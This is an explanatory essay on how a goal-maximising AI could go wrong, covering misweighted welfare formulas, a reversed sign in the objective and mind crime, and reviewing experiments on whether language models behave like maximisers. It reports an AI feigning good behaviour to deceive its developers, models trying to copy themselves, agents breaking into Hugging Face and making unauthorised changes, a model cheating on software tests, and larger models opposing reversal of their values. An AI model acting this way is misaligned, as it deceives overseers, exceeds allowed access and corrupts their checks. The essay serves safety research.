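Reusing stored answers is an even more tempting shortcut. Suppose computing a blissful minute takes a million units of computation, and looking up the stored result takes one. With a billion units, the AI could compute 1,000 separate minutes, or compute one minute and look it up 999 million times. If a lookup feels like nothing, the second plan produces only one minute of pleasure. Bostrom and Shulman claim that consciousness takes significant computation, which suggests that lookups would feel like nothing.

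The AI must also decide how to measure time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts by the clock or how long it seems to last. An AI that went by the clock could run a mind at a thousandth of its normal speed. One second of bliss would then take nearly 17 minutes, and the AI would count 1,000 times as much pleasure from the same calculation, even though it would still seem like a second to the mind.

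### Averages and preferences

Once an AI has measured everyone's welfare, it still needs a formula for combining the results. Suppose five people have welfare 8 and five have welfare 2. The total is 50 and the average is 5. If the AI painlessly kills the second group, the average rises to 8 but the total falls to 40. An AI that maximised the average would kill them. If one of the survivors were slightly happier than the rest, the AI would then kill the other four.

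Designers could take the average over everyone who ever lives, so that killing people didn't remove them from the calculation. If an early death cut the second group's lifetime welfare from 2 to 1, the average would fall from 5 to 4.5, so the AI would not kill them. But it would still try to prevent the birth of anyone who would have a pleasant life at 4, because each such birth would lower the average. And if ten people had terrible lives at −10, adding ten more at −8 would raise the average to −9, even though a total utilitarian would count nearly twice as much suffering.

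A preference utilitarian would use a different formula. Suppose the AI's score is the number of satisfied desires minus the number of frustrated ones. A person with 600 satisfied desires and 400 frustrated ones scores 200. Satisfying all the frustrated ones would raise this to 1,000. Instead giving the person a million new desires that are already satisfied, such as wanting the Moon to exist, would raise it from 200 to 1,000,200. The AI could also create new minds with a single desire that is already satisfied, like the one about the 14 stars, and would need very little matter for each.

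These minds might feel nothing. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that digital minds could have strong desires while lacking many conscious experiences. They might instead be miserable. Bostrom and Shulman warn that developers could engineer a miserable mind to approve of its own creation, and they recommend against creating such minds. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences would not object to making them, provided they preferred being miserable.

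*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses two views that give an AI no reason to mass-produce satisfied minds. *Prior-existence* utilitarianism does not count creating new happy beings as good. An AI that followed it could still edit the desires of people who already existed, which is the mistake Hibbard admitted. *Antifrustrationism* counts frustrated preferences as bad but does not count satisfied ones as good. No universe could then be better than an empty one, so Smart's world-exploder objection applies again.

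### A reversed sign

An AI with the right theory and the right formula could still have a plus where there should be a minus. Suppose one programmer records pain as a negative number, so that a bad headache is −5. Another programmer, expecting a positive number, subtracts pain from the score. Subtracting −5 adds 5, so every headache raises the AI's score.

Sotala and Gloor point out that if an AI has a representation V of everything humans value, a small and perhaps accidental change could make it maximise −V. It would then rank agony above an empty universe and an empty universe above bliss, the reverse of the intended order, so it would use all the matter it could reach to make dolorium (matter arranged to produce suffering). This is worse than a paperclip maximiser, which has no reason to keep anyone alive to hurt them.

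Yudkowsky reportedly proposed a safeguard in 2017: never giving an AI a complete representation of human values. An AI without the information needed to identify fates worse than death can't aim for them, even if the sign of its objective is reversed. If its only task were to build a car, reversing the sign would make it avoid building cars.

The safeguard protects people from torture more than from extinction. If the objective also penalised side effects, reversing all of it would reward the AI for changing the world as much as possible. The safeguard is also hard to use in a pleasure-maximising AI, which has to distinguish states that feel better from states that feel worse. Designers could have the AI count pleasure from zero upwards and leave pain out. Reversing that objective would lead only to a universe without pleasure, but with the correct sign, the objective wouldn't penalise the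 AI for causing pain.

Sotala and Gloor also suggest giving an AI a *fallback goal*, a simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. They warn against making the fallback goal to reduce suffering when several superintelligences exist, because the others could coerce that AI by threatening to create suffering.

### Mind crime

An AI can also cause suffering while pursuing a goal that doesn't involve any. Simulating people and then deleting them is one example of what Bostrom calls mind crime. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Mindcrime* describes several ways it could arise. For example, the AI might model humans in enough detail for the models to be people, model alien civilisations that could be simulating it, or contain conscious subsystems. In one of the entry's examples, the most efficient program for allocating a computer's memory might, for all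 we know, reflect on itself enough to be a person.

The danger from models of humans arises when an AI tries to predict people accurately. In another essay, Yudkowsky argues that the model that best predicts what he would say might be detailed enough to be a person in its own right. It would believe it was Eliezer Yudkowsky, and would say so if asked.

An AI that wanted to make people happy would have an especially strong reason to build such models. Suppose it tested 1,000 ways of cheering up each of eight billion people, simulating the person for a week in each test, and one test in 100 made the simulated person miserable. The tests would produce 80 billion weeks of misery, or ten for every living person, before the AI had done anything in the outside world.

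*Suffering subroutines* are parts of a system that can feel pain. Sotala and Gloor suggest that because pain evolved to guide behaviour, an AI might find pain the simplest way to control its worker robots. They cite a psychological hypothesis that negative emotions produce specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while positive ones encourage play and exploration. A controlling AI might want only the specific reactions, and so give its workers only negative emotions. This is speculative, because nobody knows whether an engineered worker would need to feel anything to avoid damage.

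A utilitarian AI might knowingly accept such suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second's delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. If a painless design for the AI's probes took one extra day to develop, nearly 10^19 potential lives would be lost, so the AI might send probes that suffer rather than wait. A total utilitarian would have to approve if the figures were right.

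One reader of *Superintelligence 12* similarly considered an AI a qualified success if it mistreated simulated minds only until it matured enough to see that its own values forbade this, because the later benefits would be so much greater than the harm. He worried more about an AI whose values permanently allowed such mistreatment.

### What people could notice in time

Yudkowsky thinks people would notice the smile error too late. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he describes a young AI that makes people smile, which its developers take as evidence that their method works. They have no chance to mark molecular smileys as a mistake, because the AI can't make any yet. Once it can, the developers' frowns count for almost nothing against trillions of artificial smiles.

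A reader of *Magical Categories* added that the AI would have a reason to deceive its developers by behaving well. If it pleased 100 people for ten years and each smiled 50 times a day, it would produce about 18 million smiles. An AI that expected to manufacture trillions would care about those 18 million mainly because they kept its developers from interfering. Developers might still catch the error in an AI too weak to plan this deception, for example by asking it to rate descriptions of drugged or paralysed people.

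A sign error present from the start would probably be obvious within hours, since even a weak AI that wanted people to be miserable would do badly in tests. If the sign flipped during a later update, when people could no longer switch the AI off, the error would be far more dangerous. Bad formulas are easier to find, because an example with ten people can expose one before anybody builds anything. Replacing them is harder, since the alternatives also have implications many people reject.

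Mind crime leaves traces in hardware, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital inspectors could examine private computers, report any abuse and then discard their memories of everything else. But an inspector needs to know which computations involve suffering, and with the wrong theory it could miss a vast number of victims.

Mistakes about consciousness and counting are the hardest to catch, because ordinary tests would give the same results whether or not the AI had made one. An AI that had filled the universe with unfeeling machines would record a complete success. Research could reduce this risk with little delay. If an AI expected to use its resources for a billion years, spending the first century studying consciousness would lose about one ten-millionth of the total. Even if the research raised its chance of choosing a design that felt pleasure only from 50 to 51 per cent, the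 expected pleasure would rise by 2 per cent, 200,000 times the loss. A utilitarian AI that was unsure what pleasure is would therefore wait, even though each second of delay would forgo 10^14 lives. An AI whose designers had given it a fixed definition of pleasure would have no reason to investigate and would start converting matter at once.

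## Whether language models behave like maximisers

Developers train language models instead of writing down a goal for them, so only experiments can show whether these models behave like maximisers.

Three kinds of behaviour would be evidence that a language model acts like a maximiser: pursuing the same goals in different settings, continuing to pursue a goal past any sensible stopping point, and taking resources that nobody asked it to take. All three together would be alarming, but each alone proves little. A chess program has a stable goal but takes nothing outside the board, and a jammed printer can produce the same page without limit although it has no goals.

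### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot, no set of scores can describe its choices. Choosing at random would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

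The researchers then looked for scores that would fit each model's choices. Every outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for the model's wavering:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

The function Φ uses the bell curve to convert a difference in scores into a probability. If the parrot averages 1 and the bicycle 0, each with a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 92 per cent of the time. These scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability, as a maximiser of expected score would.

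Some questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, listed no options. More than 60 per cent of the time, the largest models named the answer with their own highest score.

All this suggests a fairly stable ranking of outcomes, but a ranking doesn't imply a desire for vast amounts of anything. A person who always prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water is consistent and may want only one cup. When Mazeika and colleagues varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the scores very well. On such a curve, going from 10 to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. If an AI valued paperclips in proportion to the logarithm of their number, the 2 × 10^27 clips it could make from the Earth's iron would be worth only about nine times as much as 1,000 clips. A moderate concern for people could easily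 outweigh the difference. This calculation extends the curve far beyond any quantity in the study, but it shows that an AI could have consistent preferences without valuing things in direct proportion to their number, which is the kind of preference that makes conversion attractive.

The study also compared the models' scores with how much power each outcome would give an AI. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, regardless of capability. More capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power, although a few still favoured it. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles the drive to protect one's objective that Omohundro predicted, but Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist such changes.

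### What the questions measure

The study's most quoted result is that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* later applied a similar method to other models. Critics replied that the questions were ambiguous. If the choice is between some people recovering from a terminal illness and you receiving $30, it isn't clear whether those people die if you take the money. When one critic reworded the question, GPT-4o mini chose saving lives over $30 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and both it and GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions.

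One of the researchers answered that different wordings imply different states of the world, so the scores should differ somewhat. But he agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. These concessions make it much harder to treat the scores as a goal, because a maximiser's goal should not depend on whether it reasons before answering.

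The basic finding has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scores predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices kept back for testing, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and topic. The paper also tested whether these rankings affect what models do, and reported a gap between utility and behaviour.

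Other researchers have found the same kind of gap. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that the original study relied on *stated* preferences, where a model says which outcome it would prefer, rather than *revealed* preferences, where it makes a choice it takes to be real. It cites Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate consistency in revealed preferences, and Huang and colleagues, who found that models agree almost perfectly with one another about their values but often behave differently from what they say. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

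A gap between what models say they prefer and what they do doesn't show that they have no goals. A person may say that health matters more than anything and then order chips, and we would still say that the person has goals. But the conversion argument needs an AI that acts relentlessly on its ranking of outcomes, and the strong consistency found so far is in short answers to short questions.

### Too much of a good thing

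A better test of whether a model pursues something without limit is a long task in which more is sometimes worse. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple tasks of this type. In the first, the model harvested a renewable resource, which grew back more slowly if it took too much. In the second, it had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The third task had two such quantities. In the fourth, the model divided a limited harvest between two goods, each of which was worth less the more of it the model already had. The tests used ten trials of 100 steps per task, and the models were told their reward after every step.

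Both models did well with a single target. With two targets, they often did well for a while and then pushed one quantity far past its target. One model increased its consumption at every step. On the fourth task, both models often put everything into one of the two goods. A hint to balance the two helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure. Once a model had gone wrong, it rarely recovered, even though the conversation was still far shorter than the maximum it could handle.

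Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this with a runaway optimiser, because the models drifted towards maximising a single quantity rather than acting at random. But the models were not maximising their reward. Suppose the reward for n units of a good is √n, and there are ten units to divide between two goods. Five of each earns 2 × √5, or 4.47, while ten of one and none of the other earns 3.16, so an agent maximising this reward would divide the units equally. On the tasks with targets, overshooting also lowered the reward, and the models were shown the drop.

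Defenders of the comparison can reply that the models had started to pursue a different objective from the one in their instructions. A simpler explanation is that they were continuing the pattern of their own earlier moves. A language model continues patterns in text, and after dozens of steps most of its input is a record of its own moves. If the last few were 5, 6 and 7, then 8 is an obvious continuation. A later version of *BioBlue* proposes a similar explanation, but adds that nobody knows why the problem appears only when there are several objectives.

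A machine that keeps increasing a dose can do harm whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters for the conversion story, because a model that only repeats a pattern has no reason to plan around obstacles or hide what it is doing. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers did much of the work at a hackathon in early 2025, the models are old and small, and the paper gives examples of failures without an overall failure rate. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in their account of the project, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that some trials succeeded to the end.

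### Fishing the lake empty

Several studies have tested whether groups of models can share a resource without destroying it. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. A group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, which gives it 600 tonnes a year. If it instead takes 80 per cent of the fish every month, it catches 80 tonnes, then 32, then about 13, for a total of 133 tonnes over the year.

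*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) ran simulations of this kind with a fishery, a pasture and shared pollution. Small models such as Llama-3-8B never made any of the resources last beyond the first month, and no model preserved all three in every run. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the fishery test. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months, and took less than half of it in their first harvests. GPT-4o mini and every Llama and Qwen model tested failed, typically because they took more than 70 per cent of the stock in the first month.

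Those results suggested that better models might solve the problem, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026) makes this less certain. In the study, agents using GPT, Gemini and Grok models drew on a shared energy reserve. When energy was scarce, all three groups ran the reserve below the level needed to sustain it. Telling the models to reason harder cut Gemini's average shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 on the paper's scale, which still left its reserve too low, and made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

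A single far-sighted maximiser in charge of the lake would protect the fish, at least until the final month, because that would give it a bigger catch, so greed alone doesn't make an agent a good maximiser. With several agents, each may gain by taking more before the others do, though all of them end up with less. People have the same problem with real fisheries. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how badly agents coordinate than of whether any of them has an unlimited appetite.

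### Taking what nobody offered

The agents in those simulations were at least allowed to use the resource. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental goals that nobody had requested. It compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's judgements of their answers. The researchers expected the first group to pursue such goals more. In some cases, a model asked to make money tried to copy itself.

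Copies could help the model earn money, so theories of instrumental convergence predict this sort of behaviour. But it is hard to tell whether the model worked out that copies would be useful or picked up the idea from the many stories in which an AI copies itself. A few striking cases also can't show whether the model would keep trying in a different setting, or how many resources it would acquire if it succeeded.

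In ordinary office work, models' unrequested actions are usually much duller. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for example, models made unauthorised changes in about 15 per cent of runs. In a far more serious case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They took access that nobody had offered them, but they did it for a score on one test, not to acquire an unlimited amount of anything.

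### Wrong in the same way, or wrong at random

If an AI makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If it makes a different mistake each time, it probably isn't pursuing any goal very well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of an AI's error that comes from variance. Suppose a factory needs 100 reels of wire a week. An AI that always orders 130 has an average squared error of 900, all from bias. An AI that orders 70 half the time and 130 the other half also has an error of 900, but its average order is right, so all the error is variance. An AI that orders 110 or 130 equally often has a bias² of 400 and a variance of 100, so its error-incoherence is 100/500, or 20 per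 cent.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually running each item at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between attempts. Long attempts were much less consistent than short attempts at the same question, though about as accurate, so the extra reasoning that harder questions need could explain only part of the pattern. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

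Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe that latter trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, apparently because they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

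Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Long business simulations give a similar impression. In *Vending-Bench*, which Pihlakas and colleagues cite, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops.

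Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures in their tests were not incoherent. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because error-incoherence compares separate runs and doesn't measure how single-minded an agent is within one run. Suppose an AI should divide its effort equally between two goods, but it puts everything into the first in half of its runs and everything into the second in the other half. Its average is an equal split, so its bias is zero and its error-incoherence is 100 per cent, even though it pursued a single good in every run. Pihlakas and colleagues noticed the same effect in their data, where averaging the trials hid which good the AI had favoured in each trial.

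Rare disasters also show up as variance. If an agent should never seize a server but does so in one run out of 100, bias² is 0.0001 and variance is 0.0099, so 99 per cent of the error counts as incoherent, but the seizure might be just as harmful. Averaging a model's answers over many runs reduces variance, and in a test with o4-mini the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. But Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is not possible for actions that have already changed the world.

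### An early version of the problem, or a different one

On one reading, these experiments show that language models already pursue scores past the point where a higher score serves any purpose, and lack only the power to do more damage. The best evidence for this reading is the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, which Pihlakas and colleagues also cite, describes a milder case: a model repeatedly fails software tests, then devises a way to cheat on them.

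*The Hot Mess of AI* also gives this reading some support. The researchers divide bias into two parts, one from the model failing to learn its training objective and the other from developers choosing the wrong objective. Their tasks mostly had clear right answers, so the second part was small. They worry that as models improve, variance and the first part could shrink towards zero while the second part remains. Suppose a model has a variance of 60, a learning bias of 5 and an objective bias of 3. Its bias² is 64 and its error-incoherence is 48 per cent. If better training cuts the variance to 3 and removes the learning bias, bias² falls to 9 and error-incoherence to 25 per cent. The improved model makes far fewer mistakes, but most of its remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective.

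The other reading, that the behaviour is local and inconsistent and nowhere near unlimited acquisition, fits most of the experiments better. Models rank outcomes consistently when asked but do not reliably act on the ranking. In *BioBlue*, they overshot targets in ways that lowered their own reward. Thorstad wrote that no known case of a model learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and nothing in these studies clearly contradicts him. None of the studies tests the conversion of matter. They involve attacks on computers, simulated fish and energy, and choices between sentences, and an AI could do any of these things without having a goal that required a planet's worth of matter.

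Inconsistency is poor protection, though, because developers are trying to get rid of it. A company that sells an AI to run a vending machine for a year will work hard to keep it on task, and the same improvement would let a model with a bad goal pursue it for longer. The *BioBlue* and *Hot Mess* experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may already work more steadily than those results suggest.

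An experiment could separate the two readings more clearly than any of these. Researchers could give an agent a task that has a clear end but a score that can keep rising afterwards, then block whichever method the agent uses to raise the score. A model that was only repeating itself would keep trying the blocked method or stop, whereas a maximiser would look for another way, and would do so across many settings.
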